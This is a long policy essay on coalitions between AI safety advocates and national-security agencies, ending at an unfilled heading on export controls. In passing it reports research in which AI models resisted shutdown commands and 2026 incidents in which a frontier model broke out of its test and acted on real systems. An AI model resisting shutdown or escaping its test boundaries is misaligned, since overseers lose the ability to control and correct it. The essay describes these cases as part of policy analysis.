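# Coalitions between AI safety advocates and national-security actors

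## The two partners and how to judge what each gains

Coalitions between AI safety advocates and national-security actors are alliances, mostly informal, between people who work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence and people whose job is to protect a state against its enemies. Such a coalition exists whenever two or more groups work for the same decision, such as an export rule, a testing programme or a clause in a defence contract, even if they want it for different reasons. The two sides are seldom equals. For example, a non-profit with a few dozen staff may back the same bill as a ministry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the smaller partner should enter such alliances at all, and the disagreement is hard to settle without an agreed way of telling who gained what.

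### Who the partners are

AI safety advocates include campaigning groups, independent researchers and some staff of AI companies. Many of them worry most about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group in Washington, is the closest to the security world because its president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman who later held senior civilian posts in the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, organised the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. It has also campaigned against autonomous weapons, which puts it at odds with most defence ministries. The Center for AI Safety, a research group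 in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Unlike campaigning groups, safety-minded staff at those three companies help build what the security agencies want to buy. But they work for firms that need revenue, and a company's deal with a ministry may differ from the one its safety researchers would have made.

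National-security actors are a mixed group too. They include the Department of Defense, intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency and Britain's GCHQ, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls (legal limits on selling or giving access to a technology abroad or to foreign nationals). They also include legislators whose main concern is China, many of them on or around the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which dates from 2023, and the think tanks that supply those legislators with drafts and witnesses. These actors often want different things from AI, so a safety group that talks of allying with "the national-security community" still needs to specify which of them it means. A defence buyer wants the best model soon, while a member of the China committee wants Chinese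 laboratories to have fewer chips. The Bureau sits in a department that also promotes American exports.

### Where their concerns meet and where they part

Both sides fear that a capable AI model could help a small team make a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. Security officials see familiar enemies with a better tool, while safety advocates see an early example of what frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, can do in the wrong hands. Both also worry about theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces, has the model. Officials worry that a rival state would gain the capability without having to develop it, and advocates worry that the thief could remove the safeguards and would answer to no regulator. Unreliable military systems are a third shared concern, and perhaps the most promising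 one, because officers have good reason to dislike a weapon that does something its operator did not order.

The two partners disagree about speed, secrecy, military use and limits on their own government. If a rival is close behind, defence ministries usually conclude that their own country's laboratories should go faster, whereas many safety advocates regard that haste as a large part of the danger. An agency that finds a flaw in a model tends to classify it, but outside researchers can check a safety claim only if someone publishes the evidence. Advocates who want rules for every developer of dangerous systems want them to cover the home government too, and a ministry will normally ask for an exemption.

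The two partners therefore agree most easily when the danger comes from an attacker. A danger that arises inside a friendly laboratory, without anyone intending harm, is much harder to fit into a security agency's work, yet many of the advocates care about that danger most.

### Talking, joining and bargaining

People often describe three different activities as "working with the security side". A group may borrow security language, for instance by telling a senator that uncontrolled AI threatens the nation. This commits nobody to anything, and it creates a coalition only if an official starts working for the same decision. A researcher may take a job inside an agency, where she can do a great deal of good. But she then has a superior, a security clearance and limits on what she can say in public, and her former colleagues cannot call her back if the work turns out badly. Finally, an organisation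 may bargain as a partner, offering support, expertise or a product in return for something it wants, while keeping the power to withdraw the offer.

Whether the two sides bargained affects how to judge the results. If a group only adopts an official's language, the official owes it nothing. If an agency hires safety researchers, it gains employees, and the movement they came from may lose its best critics. Only when the two sides bargain does each give something up in exchange, so only then can one ask whether the smaller partner got a fair deal.

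### Co-optation

Social scientists have long studied unequal alliances, and the idea that AI advocates most often cite against themselves is co-optation. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the US government created in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor farming region. Selznick used the term for an organisation bringing outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to itself. The Authority had powerful enemies and needed local friends, so it let the region's agricultural colleges and their advisers run its farm programme. The colleges and advisers were close to the Farm Bureau, a lobby of mostly better-off farmers. The Authority gained defenders, but in exchange the farm lobby bent the programme towards its own members, and the Authority ended up opposing other federal bodies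 that were trying to help poor tenants.

The outsiders in that story gained real power because they were strong enough to hurt the organisation. Selznick distinguished this informal co-optation from formal co-optation, in which an organisation gives people titles and committee seats but keeps control of the decisions. The Authority's local farmers' associations got mostly the formal kind. Which kind a newcomer gets depends on what it could do if the organisation turned it away, so a small AI group with no voters behind it should expect the formal kind.

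*Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's account with leading scholars to study organisations as places of political struggle between interest groups. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the Authority, gives more weight than Selznick did to the conflicts of the New Deal and to what it calls "ruthless domination". Later writers have also narrowed the meaning of "co-optation". It now usually means that a challenger receives a recognised place but not the policy it sought, and this sense is more useful for AI policy.

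### Securitization

Securitization concerns what happens to an issue rather than, as in Selznick's work, to a group. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the idea in *Security* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarizes it. Someone with authority, usually a minister or other member of an elite, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, most often the state. If the relevant audience believes this, it will accept emergency measures that the ordinary rules would forbid. Until then, the declaration is only a "securitizing move", which may fail. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, as Critical Legal Thinking points out, but governments have used terrorism, not traffic, to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

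Environmental policy is the best short example, because activists there faced much the same choice that AI safety advocates face now. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver granted that calling the issue "environmental security" could signal urgency and mobilise people, but he still advised against it. Security thinking grew out of contests between opposing wills, and hardly anyone damages the environment on purpose. The label also calls up a central, state-led response, which Richard Moss, an analyst Wæver quotes, considered ill suited to most environmental problems. It encourages people to look for culprits abroad and overlook their own contribution. More generally, elites decide what counts as a security problem, so those who already hold power can use the label to take over an issue. Wæver preferred "less security, more politics!", a phrase he coined with the Cold War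 in mind.

Much of this applies to AI. Theft by a foreign intelligence service fits the model of a contest between wills, but loss of control does not, because nobody intends it and the developer at fault may well be domestic. An advocate who persuades a government that AI is a security threat may therefore get a vigorous response to theft and very little action on loss of control. Some critics of Wæver's school, writing about climate change, reply that certain dangers are so grave that governments ought to treat them as emergencies, because governments will release the necessary resources only in an emergency. Anyone who puts a high probability on catastrophe from AI will find that argument attractive, and nothing in Wæver's theory refutes it.

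### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) examines unequal alliances through economics. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, wanted to know why costly rules with few benefits were so hard to get rid of. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for it openly because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. Both gain, and the regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer.

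The partners don't need to meet or trust each other, which is why such alliances are so common. Yandle thought they work best where a widespread public concern has a "solution" that also moves money or business towards an organised group. They also last, because a rule produced by an expensive political struggle has defenders on both sides. Reform usually has to wait for an outside shock, such as a new technology that makes the old protection worthless.

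That durability can help or hurt a smaller partner. If the rule does what the Baptists wanted, the bootleggers will help defend it for years. But bootleggers have no interest in a sober town, and a Baptist who looked at how much people drank, rather than how many laws had passed, might find that he had helped the bootleggers instead of his own cause. Yandle ended by remarking that saloons had survived a century of agitation and were usually open on Sundays too.

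In AI policy, the safety advocate is the natural Baptist. The bootlegger may be a company that wants its competitors to carry a heavier burden, or an agency that wants a larger remit. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another government economist, applies Yandle's theory to experience under several administrations and finds that the winning moral arguments vary dramatically between them. A group that has built its case on biological weapons may therefore need a different argument after an election.

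### Gamson's test

None of these ideas gives a way to score a result. The sociologist William Gamson supplied one in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), which followed 53 American groups that had challenged the established order between 1800 and 1945. He applied two tests, quoted in Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994): whether the group's opponents came to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests", and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or afterwards. Each test has a yes-or-no answer, so there are four possible outcomes, and the groups fell into them as follows.

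| Outcome | Opponents accepted the group | New advantages | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

In pre-emption, the least familiar of the four, the opponent grants much of what the group demanded but refuses to deal with the group itself, perhaps to leave it with nothing to campaign for.

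Co-optation looks rare on these figures, since 20 of the 25 groups that won acceptance also won advantages. This is only slightly encouraging for AI coalitions. Trade unions made up a large part of the sample, as Gamson's critics complained, and employers who recognised a union usually did so because it could stop work. A security agency that invites an AI researcher onto a panel is under no such pressure. In a later review, Amenta (2010) reserves the term "political social movement" for those who mobilise ordinary citizens for sustained political action, though their methods can include lobbying and lawsuits. Many AI safety groups consist of a staff and some donors, so they would barely qualify.

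Giugni also reports that successful groups seemed more likely to have a single demand, to be centralised and to avoid splits. Gamson found that groups willing to use violence succeeded more often, but other scholars dispute this. Taft and Ross, who studied American labour conflicts, concluded that violence almost always harmed the union. Gamson published his full data, so Steedly and Foley were able to reanalyse it in 1979 with better statistics. They found that success was most closely tied to not trying to displace the opponent. The number of alliances came second, ahead of unity, limited goals and a willingness to use sanctions. This is probably the most encouraging single result for anyone who favours coalitions, although a count of alliances doesn't measure what a group gave up for each one.

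Jack Goldstone made the sharpest criticism in 1980, when he reanalysed the same groups and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success. Success depended instead on whether there was a nationwide crisis. Gamson and others disputed this. If Goldstone was even partly right, a coalition that wins something during a crisis may be taking credit for gains that the crisis produced.

### Five questions for every case

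A passed law is weak evidence of success for related reasons. Legislators often leave key definitions to officials, who write them later with less public attention. An agency may lack the money or will to enforce the law, and the next government may repeal it. The larger partner may also have wanted the law all along, in which case the smaller partner lent its reputation without changing the outcome. Being included in policy discussions is even weaker evidence, because it meets the first of Gamson's tests but doesn't show whether the second is met. Five questions summarize these points, and they apply to a union or a scientists' committee as well as to an AI group.

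1. What did the smaller partner want?
2. What did the larger partner want?
3. What did each of them get?
4. What did the smaller partner give up?
5. Could it leave?

The answer to the first question has to come from what the group asked for before bargaining began, because people easily persuade themselves that they wanted what they got. The third question covers what happened after the announcement, and answering it requires a guess at what the larger partner would have done alone. A group may give up a public position, its freedom to speak, or another ally who will not forgive it. Leaving means more than resigning, because it depends on outside leverage, meaning what the smaller partner can still do to get its way if the larger one refuses, such as striking, suing or winning votes.

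In an invented case, fifteen researchers form an association to make AI companies publish every incident in which a system acted against instructions and staff could not quickly stop it. The interior ministry wants to be told immediately when foreign spies break into an AI company. Both back a bill, which passes and requires companies to report "serious AI incidents" to the ministry within three days. Officials define these incidents to include break-ins and theft but not loss of control, and they keep the reports secret. The association's director joins the advisory board. To get this far, the association dropped its campaign against the ministry's use of AI in surveillance, and the director signed a secrecy agreement.

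The researchers' association won acceptance but no new advantages, which Gamson calls co-optation, though newspapers would call it a victory for the researchers. The researchers wanted control failures to be published and did not get this, while the ministry got all the prompt warning of espionage it wanted. The association also gave up a campaign and part of its director's freedom to speak. It can resign from the board, but the law will remain in force if it does, and it has no members to mobilize or votes to influence.

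Suppose instead that the bill is two votes short and that two legislators will follow the association's advice. The association can then insist that the bill itself require publication and define an incident to include loss of control, and the ministry must agree or lose its law. The association has that power only until the vote. If it accepts a promise that officials will sort out the definition afterwards, it is in the same position as in the first version of the story.

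## The argument for and against security allies

Few AI safety groups will ever be able to decide whether a bill passes, so the debate about security allies is mostly about what a group can expect without that influence. Some advocates think a government that understands the danger will restrain AI for its own reasons, even if the advocates have little to bargain with. Critics expect the government to accept the warnings about AI but not restrain it. Others would rather look for allies among workers, churches and voters, or make a separate deal over each law.

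### The case for security allies

Unlike non-profits, security agencies have legal powers, secret intelligence on foreign laboratories, and the attention of politicians in both American parties. *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren’t Doing Nearly Enough* (Ball, 2026) argues that AI already poses immediate risks to national security and that both parties could agree on clear steps against them. Ball wrote it with an adviser from the opposite party, and each had guided AI policy under a different president. Bipartisan support is a large part of the appeal for advocates who expect the White House to change hands every few years.

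Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a more ambitious case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The three are themselves a small coalition. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and later chaired a US commission on AI and national security, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a data company that sells to the Department of Defense. They think governments will compete over superintelligence (AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every mental task) regardless of what anyone asks of them.

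"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary pause because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and because no government could check that its rival had stopped. It also rejects an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, arguing that satellites would spot the site and that China would have reason to fear the project whether it succeeded or failed. If the Americans controlled a superintelligence, they could dictate terms to China, and if they lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. So China would try to wreck the project before it finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one.

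Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A government would begin by spying on its rival's project and covertly tampering with the training of its models. It could then escalate to overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them and, as a last resort, to missile strikes. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence, and the resulting delay prevents many of the accidents that safety advocates fear. This works even if security officials don't worry about losing control of their own country's AI, because each government only has to fear its rival's project.

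The rest of the strategy is more conventional. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft and build chip factories at home. They would also buy AI-enabled weapons and bring AI carefully into military command, so an advocate who accepts the whole strategy accepts a good deal of military AI.

The argument relies on Chinese saboteurs to hold back American laboratories, but it is the job of American security agencies to stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. But they also want AI companies to guard their weights against terrorists, and a counter-intelligence service would find it very hard to keep terrorists out while letting Chinese saboteurs in.

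They also concede that competition makes officials reckless. A government might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, would accept no more than three chances in a million that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. A frightened government may therefore restrain AI or gamble on it, probably depending on whether its officials fear the technology or the rival more.

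Other advocates make a more modest case for talking to the military. If analysts and programme managers read the basic research on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, they could decide in advance which warning signs should bring a model under oversight like that for nuclear technology. Supporters recognise that officials may garble the ideas, but regard that as a risk to manage. One objection, drawn from Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear bargaining, is that a foreign government that knows American officials badly want to prevent a disaster can threaten to make it more likely and demand concessions. Another is that an AI system that obeyed an army perfectly could still be very bad for everyone else.

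That objection also applies to proposals to fund alignment research through defence contracts. The reasoning behind them is sound but incomplete. Officers want dependable weapons, and a ministry has far more money than the philanthropists who support most independent safety work. But the ministry would choose which problems researchers study. It will pay to find out whether a system obeys its operator in the field, but it has much less reason to ask whether anyone should build the next, more capable system, or to publish the answer.

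### The case against

Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), argues that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering, an older profession, and have helped the armed forces adopt systems that safety engineers would have rejected. The usual worry about co-optation is that the armed forces will capture the AI safety movement, which Khlaaf and Myers West say has not happened.

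Khlaaf and Myers West begin with the question of how safe is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civil nuclear power, held that experts should estimate a risk and that a democratic society should decide whether to bear it. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that companies and safety organisations have set their own limits instead, and defend loose ones by citing a race with China and speculative dangers of extinction.

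The change is hard to notice because the words have stayed the same. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The engineer has to show that the system meets an existing limit, which for the most critical equipment can be no more than one failure in ten thousand demands. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a "safety case" to help set the limit. Other proposals call for developers to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the catastrophe or giving a numerical limit. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about general tests of a model's abilities. An aviation regulator certifies a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, whereas AI developers offer scores on puzzles and generic tasks as evidence about models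 that may help to choose military targets.

An officer who sees the familiar words may approve a system that only looks safe. Khlaaf and Myers West cite the Israeli army's use of general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, even though such models perform poorly in Arabic. A mistranslation can pass into another system that recommends targets, and the errors accumulate. They also expect harm to civilians at home, because military standards can set a precedent for those governing policing or power grids.

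In partial reply, advocates can fairly say that the older methods work best when engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail, and help less with a model that finds its own way around its limits. That danger has become less speculative since Khlaaf and Myers West wrote. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which a frontier model broke through the boundaries of its test and acted against real computer systems. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat AI companies and safety organisations as more or less one group, though the Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns against autonomous weapons. Nor do they show how much difference the talk of extinction made. Armed forces wanted AI long before most of their officers had heard of alignment, and would surely have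 found other reasons to adopt it quickly.

These replies do not answer their point about standards. An advocate who persuades a ministry to measure safety by general capability tests may help it skip slower tests of a particular weapon, and people could die as a result even if no one loses control of an AI system.

Other opponents worry more about secrecy. Companies already hide a great deal about their models, and military classification adds to the secrecy. Supporters of an alliance answer that some results ought to stay secret, such as a method for making a pathogen. That is a good reason for an agency to withhold the method, but not the fact that a model failed a test or what the company did about it.

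Another concern is that such alliances could speed up the AI race. If advocates convince officials that AI will decide the next war, each side will respond to the other's spending and deadlines with its own, and both will have less time for testing. Even if the race is already under way, as Hendrycks and colleagues would say, it can still speed up, and their own remarks about reckless officials suggest how.

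Finally, some people distrust the agencies because of what they have done. The FBI, for instance, tapped Martin Luther King's telephones in the name of national security. Supporters of an alliance usually reply that the agencies will shape AI policy anyway, so a movement that refuses to deal with them only removes a moderating voice. That is a reasonable argument for talking to an agency but not for allying with one, because it would justify staying in any alliance, however badly it was going.

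### Other allies, or one law at a time

Someone who distrusts security agencies may still agree that safety groups are too weak to win alone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay from the spring of 2026, argues that the missing allies are ordinary people outside the field. A San Francisco protest that March against the race to build more powerful AI drew a couple of hundred people at most. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives, reported raising more than $75 million.

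Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. Transformer names customers, workers, investors and voters as the people with the most leverage over large companies. The same reasoning applies to unions and churches, whose members turn up and vote. Most of these people care about jobs, surveillance, children or a data centre near a school. McCoy thinks these complaints have the same source as the fear of extinction, which is that a few investors and executives have enormous power and answer to nobody. In February 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the two writers most closely associated with warnings of extinction.

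Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI politics, opposes building a popular movement. He fears that AI safety would become an "omnicause", a movement for everyone's grievances at once, and would then drop its original concern, the risk of extinction. Popular demands, such as a halt to new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. A clumsy campaign could also waste what he sees as the safety community's main assets, namely its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulating AI. Transformer counters that extinction already comes last among the public's worries about AI, according to a 2025 poll by Seismic, and so may need a coalition to reach the agenda at all. Both could be right, since a popular movement might well get AI onto the agenda but lose the clause on loss of control during negotiations.

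The term "AI safety" is a weak point in any broad alliance of this kind because members can mean different things by it. To a parent it can mean protection from predatory chatbots, to a union member a secure job, to an officer a dependable weapon, and to a researcher human survival. The allies can overlook these differences while they are only marching together, but once a committee drafts a bill, someone has to define the term. An opponent can then offer the least demanding definition and claim to have given the allies what they asked for. The term may also become a liability. Vice-President JD Vance told an international summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and in the same speech he praised reliable power plants. As Khlaaf and Myers West point out, safety engineering makes power plants reliable.

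An organization also has to answer for what its allies say. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, to lead its work with the public. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language.

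Bargaining over one law at a time avoids some of these problems. The partners agree on a text, push for it and then end the partnership. A safety group could back a China hawk's bill on chips and later a union's bill on workplace monitoring, without having to defend either partner's other opinions. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 was somewhat similar. Its one demand was a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and its signatories came from across a wide ideological range, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. Signing a statement carries little risk, however. A legislator who takes a real political risk for a safety group will expect some loyalty in return, and a group that changes partners with every bill can't offer much.

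### What security practitioners believe

Whether officials would make good allies depends partly on what they think about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them in a survey run by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, with support from the Future of Life Institute. The survey was therefore itself the work of a small coalition between security specialists and safety advocates. Of the 350 people invited, 111 completed the questionnaire between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Among these respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, and nearly half of that group had served in the Department of Defense.

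Many of their answers would please a safety advocate. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, although the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. About a quarter saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Thirty-eight per cent wanted an even balance between speed and safety, while 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Only 10 per cent would prioritise AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading laboratories are trying to build.

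The respondents also favoured limits on their own side, but much more strongly for some uses than for others:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could set off escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
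| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would restrict the armed forces very little, since hardly anyone there proposes to do it. Limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy would interfere with work that agencies want to do now, and the respondents split almost evenly on those limits. Advocates can therefore expect to reach agreement most easily on limits that interfere least with what agencies want to do.

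The survey's most striking result comes from only 56 people, those who gave definite answers about both the risk of an AI catastrophe and the limit of the risk they consider acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 61 per cent of them, or about 34 people, put the risk at or above their limit. That figure includes people whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. Only 45 per cent, or about 25 people, gave an estimate in a higher range than their limit.

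The institute found its respondents through professional networks and then through those respondents' recommendations, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to answer. The figures describe these 111 people and can't be used to estimate what share of the defence establishment agrees with them. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports a similar mood among foreign-policy experts, who disagreed about almost everything except that nobody is prepared to govern the AI that may be coming.

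Even a perfect sample wouldn't show what the agencies will do. The Department of Defense wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and officials who privately disagree still have to carry out that strategy. In their written answers, respondents complained that there is no procedure for acting on a warning sign of loss of control, and that the government lacks the staff to check what AI companies tell it. These complaints weaken the claim that security agencies would bring expertise to an alliance, but they also give safety researchers something to offer. Around three-quarters of the respondents rated testing and evaluation as an effective protection against catastrophe, and the agencies can't yet do enough of it themselves.

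### Whether mixed coalitions win more often

All three camps make claims about which partners help a cause, and political scientists have tested similar claims on ordinary lobbying. Robin Phinney's 2017 book on diverse coalitions supplies much of the theory. LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* applies the idea to committee chairs, who have little time and prefer bills that have a chance of advancing, which varied support suggests. In 2017 the opponents of the Republican tax bill outnumbered its supporters but represented a narrower range of interests, and the bill passed. A wide range of interests opposed that year's health-care bill, and they may have given political cover to the senators who voted it down. These two bills only illustrate the idea, but Geoffrey Lorenz's 2020 study found more broadly that congressional committees were more likely to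 take up bills whose supporters came from many different interests.

The advantage of a diverse coalition seems to depend on how much attention an issue gets. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She reasoned that a diverse coalition shows policymakers that a proposal has broad support, but that its members find it harder to work together. According to PoliSciData's summary of her results, diverse coalitions did better on prominent issues, while coalitions of similar groups did better on obscure ones. If this holds for AI, a broad alliance should do better in a public fight over autonomous weapons, while a few like-minded experts may do better on the technical wording of a chip rule.

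After a law passes, American agencies propose detailed rules and invite comments on them. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed comments that organisations had signed together on nearly 350 rules from 2005 to 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but they did not favour bipartisan coalitions or those dominated by business. Advocates who value security allies mainly for their standing in both parties may therefore find that it helps persuade senators but has little influence on the officials who later write the definitions.

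These studies can't settle the argument about AI. Groups may choose to form diverse coalitions around proposals that were already likely to succeed. The studies also measure the success of the coalition as a whole, so they don't show whether its smaller members got what they wanted. Finally, the coalitions they cover consisted of private groups asking a government for something. A security agency is part of the government, so a safety group that allies with one has a partner that may also write the rule, enforce it and decide who gets an exemption.

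### The security label and the public

An alliance with security agencies usually brings security language with it. Teresa Myers and colleagues tested the effect of such language in a 2012 study of climate change. They randomly assigned 1,127 Americans to read one of three versions of a hopeful news article about the benefits of action, which focused on risks to the environment, public health or national security. The health version was the most likely to arouse feelings associated with support for climate policy. The security version may have backfired among readers who already doubted or dismissed climate change, because it seemed to make some of them angry.

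Because the readers were randomly assigned their versions, the wording itself probably caused the difference. None of the lobbying studies provides causal evidence this strong. But the experiment measured feelings after a single article, and climate change was already a partisan issue in the United States, while AI is only partly one today. It also tested the public, whereas most advocates who use security language are addressing officials. The result matters more to a group that wants support from both. Language that gets advocates a hearing at the Pentagon might irritate the voters whom McCoy and Sherman hope to recruit, and the same experiment could be run on AI to test this.

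### Where the positions predict different outcomes

The sharpest disagreement is about how governments respond to a scare, such as a model escaping its developer's control or a Chinese laboratory catching up. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to grow wary of dangerous projects and look for ways to check on each other. Those who fear a race expect governments to increase budgets, move deadlines forward, and apply any new restrictions to foreigners. The two predictions differ most clearly on how governments will treat domestic laboratories, so a rule that slows an American developer would be much better evidence for the alliance than one that slows a Chinese developer.

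The camps also expect different rules. If security allies deliver what advocates want, laws and contracts should cover loss of control alongside theft and terrorism, and at least some of the duties should bind the government's own agencies. Critics expect the rules to deal with attackers and exempt the military. They would also expect new safety tests to replace old ones. Khlaaf and Myers West would count a new testing programme as a loss if a defence ministry used it to replace its normal checks on a weapon, even if safety researchers had designed every test.

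Optimists and critics also expect different results when an agency keeps findings secret. An optimist can accept some secrecy but should still expect companies to change their models because of what the agency found. A critic expects outside researchers to know less than before and to be unable to tell whether anything changed.

People who prefer popular allies predict that a safety group will lose influence over a security agency once the agency has what it needs, because the group can't punish it for breaking a promise. They think a group backed by unions or voters can come back at the next election. Leicht's objection implies that such a group will come back with a different demand. The test is whether the clause on loss of control is still in the bill after the unions and parents' groups have got the clauses they wanted.

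## Export controls on chips and models, 2022 to 2026

Controls on selling advanced AI chips to China are the first real test of these predictions, because several safety groups have lobbied for them alongside legislators whose main worry is China. Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones. The US government can therefore slow a country's AI development by stopping Nvidia from selling to it.

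Security officials and China hawks want to deny advanced chips to the Chinese armed forces and keep American companies ahead. AI safety advocates who support export controls have other reasons. If fewer companies are close to the frontier, each is under less pressure to skip tests, and a company with a year's lead can spend some of that time on safety. Chips are also among the few parts of AI that anyone can count, so a government that tracks them, as Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, knows roughly who could train a dangerous model. But the controls will gain time for safety work only if American laboratories don't use their lead to build faster.

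### What the safety groups asked for

Hardly any of this reasoning appears in the groups' public letters. Carson and Cass (2025) wrote *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* for Americans for Responsible Innovation and American Compass, a conservative economic think tank. They asked Congress to make chip companies serve American buyers before Chinese ones, so that American firms, universities and start-ups would not be served last. The signatories of a second letter that autumn included former security officials such as Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Stewart Baker, a former assistant secretary of homeland security. MacKenzie announced that letter for Carson's group in *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. Carson himself argued that American laboratories needed more computing power to develop the best AI.

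The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, endorsed a different bill, the Chip Security Act, because smuggled chips were powering Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish lobbying group, supported the same bill, arguing that the United States is in a "global AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. Both endorsements focused on China, so a legislator would have had trouble telling which came from people worried about human extinction.

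| Measure | Safety group that endorsed it | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation; Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Check that exported chips stay where they should |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China |
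| MATCH Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Restrict sales of chip-making machines to China |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Pay people who report smuggling |

These groups do worry about loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) publicised research in which AI models resisted commands to shut down, and around the same time sent the Trump administration a memo against selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But it kept the two subjects in separate posts and based its case against the sales on America's technological edge. That is probably good lobbying, but it means a legislator could accept all the group's arguments about chips without agreeing to anything on loss of control.

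Safety advocates may also have had less visible influence through the Horizon Institute, a non-profit that places fellows in government offices and has links to effective altruism, the movement from which much of the AI safety field grew. One fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, before his office drafted the GAIN AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and a source close to the institute said that its fellows disagree about export controls. This evidence is not enough to credit the safety movement with the bill.

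### The first controls and the diffusion rule

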